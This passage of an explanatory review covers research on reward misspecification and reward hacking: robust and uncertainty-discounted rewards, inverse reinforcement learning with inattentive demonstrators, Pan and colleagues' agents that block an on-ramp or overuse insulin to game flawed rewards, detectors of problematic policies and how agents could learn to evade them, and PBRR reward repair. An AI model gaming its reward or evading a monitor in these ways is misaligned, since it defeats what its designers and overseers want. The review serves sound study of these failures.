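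The worst case turns out to have a simple formula. Scale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, and let E be the new policy's average written reward. Its guaranteed return is:

r · E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from those of the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy uses four routes equally often, the written reward is +1 on two of them and −1 on the other two, and r is 0.8. A policy that always takes the same +1 route has E = 1 and χ² = 3, so its guaranteed return is 0.8 − 0.6 × √2, or about −0.05, slightly worse than the reference policy's 0. A policy that alternates between the two +1 routes has χ² = 1 and a guaranteed return of 0.8. Using both routes is safer because the correlation can hold even if one of them is bad, as long as the other makes up for it.

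The correlation doesn't limit the desired reward on a fifth route that the reference policy never takes, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy has never crossed lava, this agent will never cross it either, however much the shortcut would save. Liu and colleagues' guarantee of improvement over the reference policy applies only to policies that stay where the reference policy has been. Someone also has to choose r, and a lower value makes the agent more cautious.

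### Discounting rewards that look uncertain

Worst-case planning can be extreme, and a milder option is to reduce a reward in proportion to the doubt about it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five value estimates from different random starting points and collects reward ratings from three simulated annotators. With the settings in the experiments, an action's score is:

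score = μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

The average of the five estimates is μ, the spread among them is σₘ, and the spread among the annotators is σₕ. An action with an average estimate of 4 and a combined spread of 1 scores 2, so it ranks below an action that is certainly worth 3.

The formula fails when the average is negative, because dividing then raises the score towards zero. If estimates for the lava path were spread like the values in the table above (5, 3 and −17), the average would be −3 and the spread about 12, for a score of −0.23. A path certain to be worth −1 would score −1, so the robot would choose the lava. Singha's proofs that uncertainty lowers the score apply only to positive averages. The division also cannot turn a positive score negative, so an uncertain gain always scores higher than no gain.

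Singha tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 and three traps. Each visit to a trap earned 4 under the training reward but counted as a failure under the desired one. Over the last 100 runs, the agent visited traps 274 times, 93.6% fewer than the roughly 4,290 visits by a standard agent. Its average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha presents this as the intended result of avoiding traps, but walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8, so the agent probably seldom reached it. Another table in the paper lists 10 and 141 trap visits for what seems to be the same test.

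The simulated annotators also made the task easy. All three gave ratings centred on the desired reward, and one was five times as erratic at traps as elsewhere, so their disagreement showed where the traps were. If three engineers had all forgotten about lava, there would be no such disagreement to reveal it. A fairer indication of what the method can do is its result without the annotators, when it still reduced trap visits on a smaller grid from 16.2 to 4.

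### Choosing the maps in advance

Alice could also have avoided the problem by testing her robot on better maps. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study which environments to use when a robot infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and each one is expensive.

Their method first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it always picks the environment expected to give the most new information, which is the one where the expert's behaviour depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. For example, a map with no grass is a poor choice if the weight for grass is the main unknown.

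They tested this on sets of 100 random mazes, with a program as the expert. When they skipped the first phase and chose mazes this way from the start, 20 demonstrations worked as well as 100 did when cycling through the mazes. The full method needed about 60 to catch up, so the first phase, which their proofs require, seems to be longer than necessary.

The method often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it values all reachable cells equally. Alice might likewise learn something useful from a map her robot could never complete.

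Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the inferred reward shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. For an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term, which reflects the parts of the reward that matter there but that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce this term. If no available map contains lava, for example, the weight for lava falls entirely into the second term.

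## A robot arm taught by incomplete demonstrations

A robot can also infer its reward from demonstrations alone, by searching for a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, so nobody has to write one. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. The inferred reward then serves as the training reward R, which can be misspecified if the demonstrations don't convey something the person cares about.

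*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright. She also wants to keep the coffee away from her laptop, but controlling everything at once is difficult, so some of her demonstrations pass close to it. The robot learns to keep the cup upright but goes uncomfortably near the laptop. It can't tell from the demonstrations whether she didn't mind the coffee being near the laptop or wasn't paying attention.

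Some ambiguity is unavoidable. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal for it. Inverse reinforcement learning also needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derived exactly how far a demonstrator can depart from the usual models before the inferred reward goes wrong. The coffee example departs from the usual model, which assumes that people take equal care over everything.

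### Inattention looks like indifference

As in inverse reward design, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and β measures how reliably the person chooses. Here the features are how upright the cup is, its height above the table, and its distances from the laptop and from a person nearby. A path τ has feature values φᵢ(τ), and θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i. The usual model has one β for all the features. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β:

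P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

A high βᵢ means that she attends closely to feature i, and βᵢ = 0 means that she ignores it while demonstrating.

Suppose two paths are alike except that the laptop feature is 0.2 on the near one and 0.6 on the wide one. These numbers are invented, but the formula gives the chance that she takes the wide path:

| Attention β | Weight θ | β × θ | Chance of the wide path |
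|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 88% |

Someone who cares a lot about the laptop but isn't thinking about it (β = 0, θ = 5) behaves the same as someone who is thinking about it but doesn't care about it (β = 1, θ = 0). The demonstrations depend only on the product of β and θ, so more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two. A robot that assumes equal attention throughout will estimate θ to be about 0 in both cases.

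### Finding the neglected feature

Merker and colleagues get around this by changing β. If the robot asks her to think about the laptop, her next demonstrations will show whether she cares about it. To choose what to ask about, the robot looks at how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A person who is keeping the cup upright on purpose will hold it at much the same angle every time, whereas a distance she isn't thinking about will vary.

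A spread that is large for one feature can be small for another, so the researchers simulated a demonstrator for every possible subset of the features, each attending only to the features in that subset. They repeatedly drew ten demonstrations from each demonstrator and recorded the variance of each feature. This gives two reference distributions of variance per feature, one for when demonstrators attend to it and one for when they don't.

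The robot then scores every possible set of neglected features by multiplying the likelihoods of the observed variances under that set. For example, suppose the variance in tilt has a likelihood of 0.8 if she attended to tilt and 0.1 if she didn't, and the variance in laptop distance has likelihoods of 0.05 and 0.6. The set containing only laptop distance scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The other three possibilities score 0.06 (both features), 0.04 (neither) and 0.005 (only tilt). If all four were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she neglected only laptop distance is 82%.

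A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to an apple. Otherwise the robot would ask about every object that people rightly ignore. Removing features also reduces the number of possible sets of features, which doubles with each extra feature.

Next the robot uses a fixed template to tell the user, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." She gives a few more demonstrations with that in mind, and the robot refits the reward. It assumes that she paid close attention to the laptop in the new demonstrations and little attention to it in the old ones, and the reverse for the other features.

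Suppose five of her ten original demonstrations took the wide path, and so did four of five new ones. Pooling them gives nine out of fifteen, which implies a laptop weight of about 1.0. Treating the old ones as uninformative about the laptop leaves four out of five, which implies a weight of about 3.5. Treating the two sets separately also keeps the robot from inferring that she no longer cares about spills if she lets the cup tilt a little while concentrating on the laptop.

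Merker and colleagues point out that demonstrations can also leave a feature unclear because it hardly varied in the training scenes, as when an obstacle always sits at the edge of the workspace. The method treats the low variance of such a feature as a sign of careful attention. If the reference demonstrations come from the same scenes, the two distributions will be nearly identical, and the test will not detect the problem.

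### Better weighting or better demonstrations?

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated user gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more. Whenever the demonstrations neglected a single feature, asking about the features that the variance test picked out recovered the reward faster than asking about random ones, and came close to a version that was given the right answer. With two neglected features, the advantage was less consistent. Neglecting height above the table did little harm, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be low.

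The simulation favoured the method because the simulated user's behaviour followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret it. A study with 12 people and a physical Franka arm was a harder test. Each person guided the arm by hand under three conditions, in which the robot either asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature it was unsure about. Participants gave three demonstrations of each of two tasks per condition, 216 in all.

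The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the inferred reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the whole range between the best and worst paths. The inferred reward improved by 0.021 with naming the feature, but got worse by 0.018 with no comment and by 0.016 after watching the robot (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < .001). The difference is statistically clear but only about 4% of the scale.

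Most of the named-feature condition's advantage seems to come from the weighting. Only that condition used separate attention values for old and new demonstrations. When the researchers pooled those demonstrations with equal weights, the reward got worse by 0.017, much as it did in the other two conditions. When they applied the separate weights to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies this weighting, because otherwise the robot can't know what people were attending to. That is reasonable, but the study still offers little evidence that the new demonstrations were themselves much better.

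Participants did follow the request. When the robot named a feature, they became less consistent about the others and mostly reported focusing on the right one. After only watching the robot, they often misidentified the problem, as people did in Peng and colleagues' pilot. But the explanation barely changed their average distance from the laptop (0.380 with it, 0.378 without), and the differences between people grew. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved as far away as they could.

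The explanation didn't significantly reduce workload. Five participants preferred it, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no comment. The robot's explanation always named the right feature, and the researchers had told everyone that all four goals mattered. No participant was indifferent to the laptop, so the study didn't test whether the robot could recognise indifference.

### Asking for a choice instead

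In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), the same three researchers, Merker, Walker and Bobu, replaced the extra demonstrations with preferences. The robot shows two runs and asks which is better. It keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-taught features, sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero, and discards what it had inferred about neglected ones. It then chooses the pair of runs for which the answer should be most informative, usually one that differs in laptop distance. A robot that kept its first estimate would start with the laptop hardly mattering, and would spend its early questions correcting that.

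In simulation, this beat the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions. In a study with 12 participants and ten questions per task, both the corrected starting estimate and an explanation naming the feature improved the inferred reward. Their effect sizes were very large (partial η² of 0.920 and 0.867, where 1 means a factor accounts for all the variation not due to the others). But the researchers again gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. If the variance test wrongly lists a well-taught feature, the robot discards good information about it.

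Answering questions was much less physically demanding than guiding the arm, with a physical demand score of 3.8 on a standard workload scale compared with 31.7 for the earlier participants. Overall workload was not significantly lower (17.4 against 24.2).

People given the explanation are asked to judge by one feature alone, so their answers don't show how much laptop distance matters compared with, say, keeping the cup upright. In simulations where only one feature was neglected, the version with explanations did best after a few questions and then declined. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the neglected feature becomes clearer, but they haven't tested this.

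### Instructions that narrow the state

A user could also say what matters while demonstrating. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to compute a reward from an instruction and 19 numbers describing the scene. The numbers give the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the positions of a person and a laptop, and the height of the table.

For "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks the hand and laptop positions as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be risky, because the language model makes mistakes. Instead, training adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the network if its reward changes:

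loss = L_IRL + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations. The mask mⱼ is 1 for a relevant number and 0 for an irrelevant one, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise added to number j, ℓ is the instruction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can still use a wrongly masked number if doing so lowers L_IRL enough to outweigh the penalty.

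A network that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. On a physical arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the masks reduced regret by 44.8% when a language model made them and by 59.4% when they were perfect.

Instructions, like demonstrations, can be incomplete. If the user says only "Stay away", a language model is used to compare her path with the shortest one and infer what she was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, in tests with only six simple preferences. The clarified instructions made the masks more precise, and the share of numbers marked relevant that were in fact relevant rose from 0.53 to 0.71. However, the share of relevant numbers that the masks kept fell from 0.91 to 0.88, contrary to the paper's claim that every measure improved.

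This approach might not have helped the coffee carrier. If she says "Keep the cup upright" and passes the laptop at varying distances, the language model may well mark the laptop as irrelevant. Training would then teach the network to ignore the laptop, whereas Merker and colleagues' robot would have asked about it.

### Corrections that change the list of features

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a method that lets the user change the features themselves. The user watches the robot and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model can then add a feature by writing code to compute it, broaden an existing one (from laptops to all electronics, for example), or remove one that no longer matters. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations.

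On a small grid, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 across seven kinds of faulty feature list. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that started with a long list and removed items scored as low as 0.43. In separate trials, the individual edits went wrong 4% to 9% of the time.

Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm in three series of five scenes. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than both of those alternatives. As in Peng and colleagues' main study, the researchers assigned the preferences. They also showed participants the ideal path next to the robot's own, a comparison a user at home wouldn't have.

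In one scene, a phone lies right next to the laptop, and the robot has a feature for laptops but none for phones. Staying away from the laptop also keeps the robot away from the phone, so the user sees no mistake to correct. When someone takes the laptop away, the robot no longer avoids the phone.

FLEX uses corrections only to decide which features matter. The correction "Stay even further away from the laptop" is about how much weight to give distance from the laptop, and FLEX does not use that information.

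### When the decisive feature is not on the list

Suppose the user is worried about handwritten notes on the table. Merker and colleagues' robot will never ask about them if the distance to the notes isn't among its candidate features, because it then has no variance to measure for that distance. Even if the distance is a candidate, the language model may remove it, because the model is prompted to leave out any feature whose importance is unclear.

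In Masked IRL, none of the 19 numbers gives the position of the notes, so no mask can select it. The network receives the position of the robot's hand, so it might learn to avoid the place where the notes lay during the demonstrations, and keep avoiding it after someone moved them.

FLEX can add the notes only if the user notices and mentions the problem and the scene description includes the notes. The prompts forbid the language model from using objects or properties missing from that description, so it could extend the correction to all paper documents only if "paper" were a listed property.

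A robot may still be able to detect that something is missing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate the weights θ and a single overall β together. In their example, a person keeps pushing the arm down because she wants cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for height. Her pushes look nearly random under any weights the robot tries, so its estimate of β is low. The robot can treat this as a sign that its features can't explain her pushes, instead of settling on the weights that fit them least badly.

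This fails when the existing features explain her behaviour fairly well. If the notes lie beside the laptop, a path that avoids them looks like one that avoids the laptop, and β stays high. Bobu and colleagues expect such confusion to be more common when the robot chooses among more possible rewards, and think only more varied input from the person can resolve it. A low β could also mean that she was careless.

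### Mistakes about the options a person had

Inferring a reward from someone's choice also requires knowing what else they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the shelf, but she didn't notice it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

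As a made-up example, suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that she values the flashy packet 2 points more than the plain one and a 50% probability that she values it 2 points less. If she saw both packets and β is 1, she would buy the flashy one 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second, so her purchase raises the probability that she prefers the flashy one from 50% to 88%. If she saw only the flashy packet, she would have bought it either way, and the probability should have stayed at 50%.

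Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on small grids with lava, using simulated demonstrators who picked the best path from a limited set. They measured how much worse the robot did than one that knew the demonstrator's real options. The median loss was zero for every type of error, which means many errors did no harm, and the robot could do better by luck. The gains and losses cancelled out on average when the demonstrator could take the best path and either the options the robot assumed she had included all her real ones, or her real options included all the assumed ones.

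The worst results came when the robot wrongly assumed that the demonstrator could take the best path and also missed some of her real options. The average loss was then 2.06 and the largest 24.7. When the robot made the same wrong assumption but included all her real options, the average was 0.23. In one of the worst cases, the demonstrator had two bad options and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set left out her other option but included several shorter paths with less lava, so it concluded that she liked long paths and lava, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a generous list of what the person might have done, although their choice sets were mostly random and not based on how people actually behave.

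The same mistake could easily happen with the coffee cup. If the arm is too stiff to steer widely around the laptop, the user might pass at 30 centimetres because she can't manage more. A robot programmed to assume she could have passed at 60 will underestimate how much she cares about avoiding the laptop. Asking her to concentrate on the laptop wouldn't correct this, since the new demonstrations would have the same limit. The robot could avoid the problem by having her choose between two recorded runs, because it has a record of exactly which options she was shown, though she may still overlook how they differ.

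## Traffic, lockdown and insulin policies trained on flawed rewards

Comparing recorded runs can also help repair a reward someone has already written. Most of the test cases for this come from an earlier paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which studied whether a flawed reward does more harm as agents become more capable.

The experiments used four simulators. In the first, a policy drives a few self-driving cars among many simulated human drivers on a highway. In the second, it manages an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and each day raises, lowers or maintains the level of social-distancing rules. In the third, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river.

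For these tasks they wrote nine flawed training rewards, each paired with a desired reward for scoring the results. They sort the flaws into three kinds, using traffic examples. A reward can give the right things the wrong weights, for example by penalising hard acceleration too lightly when the city wants both short commutes and low emissions. It can use the wrong measure of the right thing, such as judging congestion by cars' average speed instead of their average commute time. Its scope can also be too narrow. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

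Five of the nine rewards, including one traffic reward of each kind, led to a drop in desired reward as the agents' networks grew. The fourth traffic reward, which penalised acceleration too lightly, did not cause a drop.

### Why the cars blocked the on-ramp

The best-known failure comes from rewarding average speed. Self-driving cars wait on a ramp to join a busy highway, and when they merge, the highway traffic has to slow down. Small networks learned to merge anyway, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which kept the average speed high because the highway traffic never had to brake.

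An example with invented numbers shows why this earns more reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp, each trip is 1 kilometre, and a run lasts 300 seconds. A car that never merges counts as having a 300-second commute.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 25 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 25 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed (training reward) | 25 m/s | 27.3 m/s |
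| Average commute (to be kept short) | 40 s | 57.6 s |

With these speeds, blocking the ramp raises the average speed as long as fewer than one in six cars are on it. The average can rise even if a few cars never arrive, because a stopped car can lower it only by that car's own share. This limit holds however long the car waits, but its commute time keeps growing.

### What more capable agents did

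Pan and colleagues varied the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks typically earned more training reward but, with the five harmful rewards, less of the desired reward. In four of those five cases the drop was sudden. The researchers call this a phase transition, meaning that at a certain network size the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour, such as stopping on the ramp instead of merging. Someone extrapolating from only the smaller networks would not have predicted the drop.

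They also tried other ways of making agents more capable. When the traffic policy could control acceleration more finely, it earned about the same training reward but less desired reward. More testing for infections gave the epidemic policy better information, but its results were slightly worse. In Riverraid, with a reward that put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the desired one. Pan and colleagues list that reward among the four harmless ones, presumably because the problem didn't appear when they enlarged the network. The count of five harmful rewards therefore depends on which kind of capability they varied.

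In the epidemic task, the training reward covered health and the economy but left out political backlash against restrictions. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as harmful because people may resent strict rules when they see few signs of infection. Under a different desired reward, the same policy might count as a success.

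In the insulin task, the training reward was a medical measure of risk, and the desired reward was the expected cost to a patient who has trouble paying. At the assumed prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks reduced the patient's risk, but they used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall.

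Checking whether the training reward and the desired reward usually agree would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between them over 30 runs, once for a policy early in training and once for the policy with the highest training reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policies but mostly still high, even in cases where the desired reward had fallen. Among the tasks they checked, it was negative only for the average-speed reward at the on-ramp.

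### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

If nobody can measure the desired reward, people can still compare a new policy with one they have checked and found acceptable. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this called Polynomaly. At regular intervals during a run of the new policy, a detector computes the probability each policy assigns to each action in the current situation. It measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, then takes the average or range of those distances over the run.

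The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are two standard measures of the distance between probability distributions.

| Task and flaw | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
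| On-ramp, narrow scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| On-ramp, average speed | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did poorly on at least one task, and a designer who doesn't know what is wrong with the reward can't tell which detector to use. Both averages performed close to chance on the blocked on-ramp. The samples were small, with 10 to 23 policies per task, and one of the researchers decided which policies were problematic.

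A more basic difficulty is that distance from the trusted policy measures how different a policy is, not how bad it is. The trusted policies were only moderately good, so an excellent policy would also differ from them and look suspicious. Pan and colleagues suggest that training could penalise whatever a detector flags, but warn that this would train the agent to evade the detector.

### Correcting the reward instead of the policy

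*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, October 2025, revised 2026) proposed changing the reward itself. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), automates the cycle of training an agent, watching it and editing its reward, which the Hungry Thirsty experts did by hand.

PBRR keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction, g:

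repaired reward(s, a, s′) = written reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. A suitable g can turn any reward into any other, so the formula doesn't limit the repair. The method is useful when g needs to be nonzero in only a few places, because a small correction should take fewer preferences to learn than a whole reward.

In the first round, g is zero everywhere and the system trains a policy on the written reward. It records runs from this policy and from a reference policy, which might imitate a few demonstrations. It then pairs every run from one policy with every run from the other and collects a preference for each pair. A neural network learns g from all the preferences so far, and in the next round the system trains a new policy on the repaired reward.

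To learn from preferences, the system needs a model of how they depend on reward. PBRR uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is standard in this field:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(return of A − return of B))

Two runs with equal returns are equally likely to be preferred, and a larger gap in returns makes the choice more predictable. In a constructed example, the written reward gives a bad run 10 and a good run 6. The person prefers the good run, but the model gives that choice a probability of 1/(1 + e⁴), or 0.018. If g lowers the bad run's return by 6, to 4, the probability rises to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88.

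Adding 6 to the good run would work equally well, since 12 against 10 is also a gap of 2. The preference alone can't determine which correction to make, so PBRR adds two more terms to the quantity that it minimises in training:

loss = L_pref + λ₁ · average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over pairs the written reward ranks correctly + λ₂ · average of g(preferred run)² over the other pairs

L_pref is the usual preference loss, the sum of −ln P over the choices people made. In the example, it falls from 4.02 to 0.13 with either correction. The second term penalizes changes to the rewards of both runs, τ₁ and τ₂, in any pair that the written reward ranks correctly. The third penalizes changes to the preferred run's reward in any pair that the written reward ranks incorrectly. This third term is zero if the correction subtracts 6 from the bad run's reward, and 36λ₂ if it adds 6 to the good run's.

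### Why it is better to lower the bad run

The choice affects what the agent tries next. Suppose the good run came from the reference policy, and there is a third kind of run that neither policy has produced yet.

| Run | Written reward | After lowering the bad run | After raising the good run | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad run | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Untried run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
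| Good run, from the reference policy | 6 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

If g lowers the reward of the bad run, the next policy chooses the untried run, which is the best of the three. If g instead raises the reward of the good run, the next policy copies the reference policy and never tries the untried run.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observed this in a small grid world where a robot has to water tomatoes. Their reference policy watered only three of them. With the usual preference loss alone, the system learned a high reward for visiting those three, and the new policies did so without exploring the tomatoes on the other side of the grid. The system performed much better with all three terms.

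This design assumes that written rewards mostly go wrong by rewarding something too much, as the CoastRunners reward did with hitting targets. When a written reward gives too little for something good, the correction should raise it, but the extra terms discourage increases. The weights on these terms therefore shrink as the system collects more pairs that the written reward ranks correctly, so the correction depends more on the preferences.

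The method can still get stuck. For example, the table could include a fourth run that is worth 10 to the user but has a written reward of only 5. Once the policy produces the run worth 9, the user prefers it to the reference policy's run, which agrees with the written reward. The comparison therefore leads to no further correction, and the agent never tries the fourth run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example.

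### Four flawed rewards and their repairs

PBRR was tested on three of Pan and colleagues' simulators and the tomato grid. Simulated users chose between runs according to a Bradley-Terry model based on the desired reward.

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | What the policy does | Reference policy | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few drives by a human-like driver model | 361 |
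| Epidemic | No political cost | Keeps strict rules when infections are low | Imitates governments' real strategies | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Cost of treatment instead of health risk | Saves money at the expense of health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Tomatoes | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters a few of the tomatoes | 361 |

The insulin task reverses Pan and colleagues' version, in which health risk was the flawed reward and cost was the desired one. Either measure can be a misspecified version of the other, depending on the patient.

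Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with several alternatives. One learned a reward from scratch, using preferences between the pairs of runs on which five reward networks' predictions differed most. Another, residual reward modelling, learned a correction to the written reward, as PBRR does, but used the usual preference loss and no runs from a reference policy. Others limited how far the policy could depart from the reference policy, with or without learning from preferences.

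After two rounds, PBRR beat every alternative in all tasks except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in every task and outperformed all four reference policies. Several alternatives sometimes got worse as they received more preferences. That would be a serious problem in practice, because a designer who can't measure the desired reward wouldn't know when to stop.

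The main results average only three training runs per method, which is few when training is this noisy. The revised paper adds six more, though with fewer rounds in every task except the tomato one. Across all nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round, again except in traffic, and no alternative was significantly better once PBRR had received any preferences. "At least one round" is a lenient standard, but PBRR was consistently better on average from the second round on.

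Removing parts of the method shows that both the loss and the choice of runs matter. With only the usual preference loss, PBRR was less stable and earned less of the desired reward in all four tasks. The other repair methods were still less efficient than PBRR when given the three-part loss, except in traffic. The second term of the loss mattered most in the epidemic task and the third in the insulin task, while either term was enough in the other two tasks.

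PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, apparently because the reference runs don't have to be good as long as they differ from the trained policy's in a useful way. But the written reward has to contain some information. When the researchers replaced it with the output of a random network in the tomato task, PBRR failed to reach good performance, and they recommend learning from scratch in such cases.

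### How much work would this be for a person?

No person answered these questions. At one comparison a minute, a single round of the epidemic task would take 104 hours. The 6,241 pairs come from only 79 runs of each policy, so a person could answer them all by ranking the 158 runs once. But each run consists of 192 decisions about restrictions, and judging even one run could take longer than a minute.

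People also make mistakes, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the simulated users in the tomato task less reliable. Their accuracy on a pair they would have judged correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%. PBRR did noticeably worse with these users, although a slight increase in noise made no difference. They did not repeat this test on the harder tasks.

### A guarantee relative to the reference policy

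Under certain conditions, PBRR's policy is provably no worse than the reference policy. In symbols, with r for the desired reward:

J_r(policy trained on the repaired reward) ≥ J_r(reference policy)

The proof requires a preference for every pair of runs that the two policies could produce from the same starting state. The preferences must be free of errors and must follow the regret of each run, meaning here how much worse each action was than the best action available at that moment. The repaired reward must reproduce all these preferences, the policy must be optimal for it, and the weights of the two extra terms must shrink to zero. The policy must also be unchanged since the previous round, because otherwise the preferences would be about a policy no longer in use.

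An optimal policy's runs have no regret under the repaired reward, so they do at least as well as any reference run under that reward. The repaired reward orders these pairs of runs as the user's preferences do, so the optimal policy's runs also do at least as well under the desired reward, and averaging over runs gives the result.

The experiments don't meet these conditions. The simulated preferences contained random errors and were based on each run's total reward instead of its regret. PBRR did well with a random reference policy, but a guarantee of doing no worse than random is weak. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing.

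Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the repaired reward is then "unhackable" as Skalse and colleagues define it, meaning that the repaired and desired rewards never rank two policies from a given set in opposite orders. For the cleaning robot, suppose that all three rooms matter equally and each policy is a choice of which rooms to clean. A written reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is then unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

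Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies allows some unhackable pairs of rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent. The set in the PBRR result contains only two policies, the trained one and the reference. In the table of runs above, the repaired reward is unhackable for the run worth 9 and the reference run because it ranks the first above the second, as the user does. If the set also includes the fourth run, which is worth 10 but has a written reward of 5, the repaired reward becomes hackable. Calling the repaired reward unhackable therefore adds little to saying that the trained policy is no worse than the reference.

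A second set of theorems covers a version of PBRR that can compare other policies when that would be more informative, which could help it discover runs like the fourth. If the desired return is a weighted sum of known features, total regret after T rounds grows at most roughly in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The main experiments did not include this extra exploration because finding the most informative policies is intractable in the larger tasks.

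### Training for longer on the repaired reward

A repaired reward might work only for the policies that helped produce it. To check this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards, using different random seeds and training for longer than during the repair. Performance held up in the traffic task, improved in the epidemic task, and eventually declined in the insulin task.

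They suggest training new policies for about as long as during the repair. This is sensible, but it implies that the repaired insulin reward was still misspecified and that the flaw did not show up in shorter training. Pan and colleagues saw the same pattern with Riverraid. Another round of preferences on the overtrained policy might reveal what went wrong, but it would require another 1,521 comparisons.

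### Marking the bad part of a run

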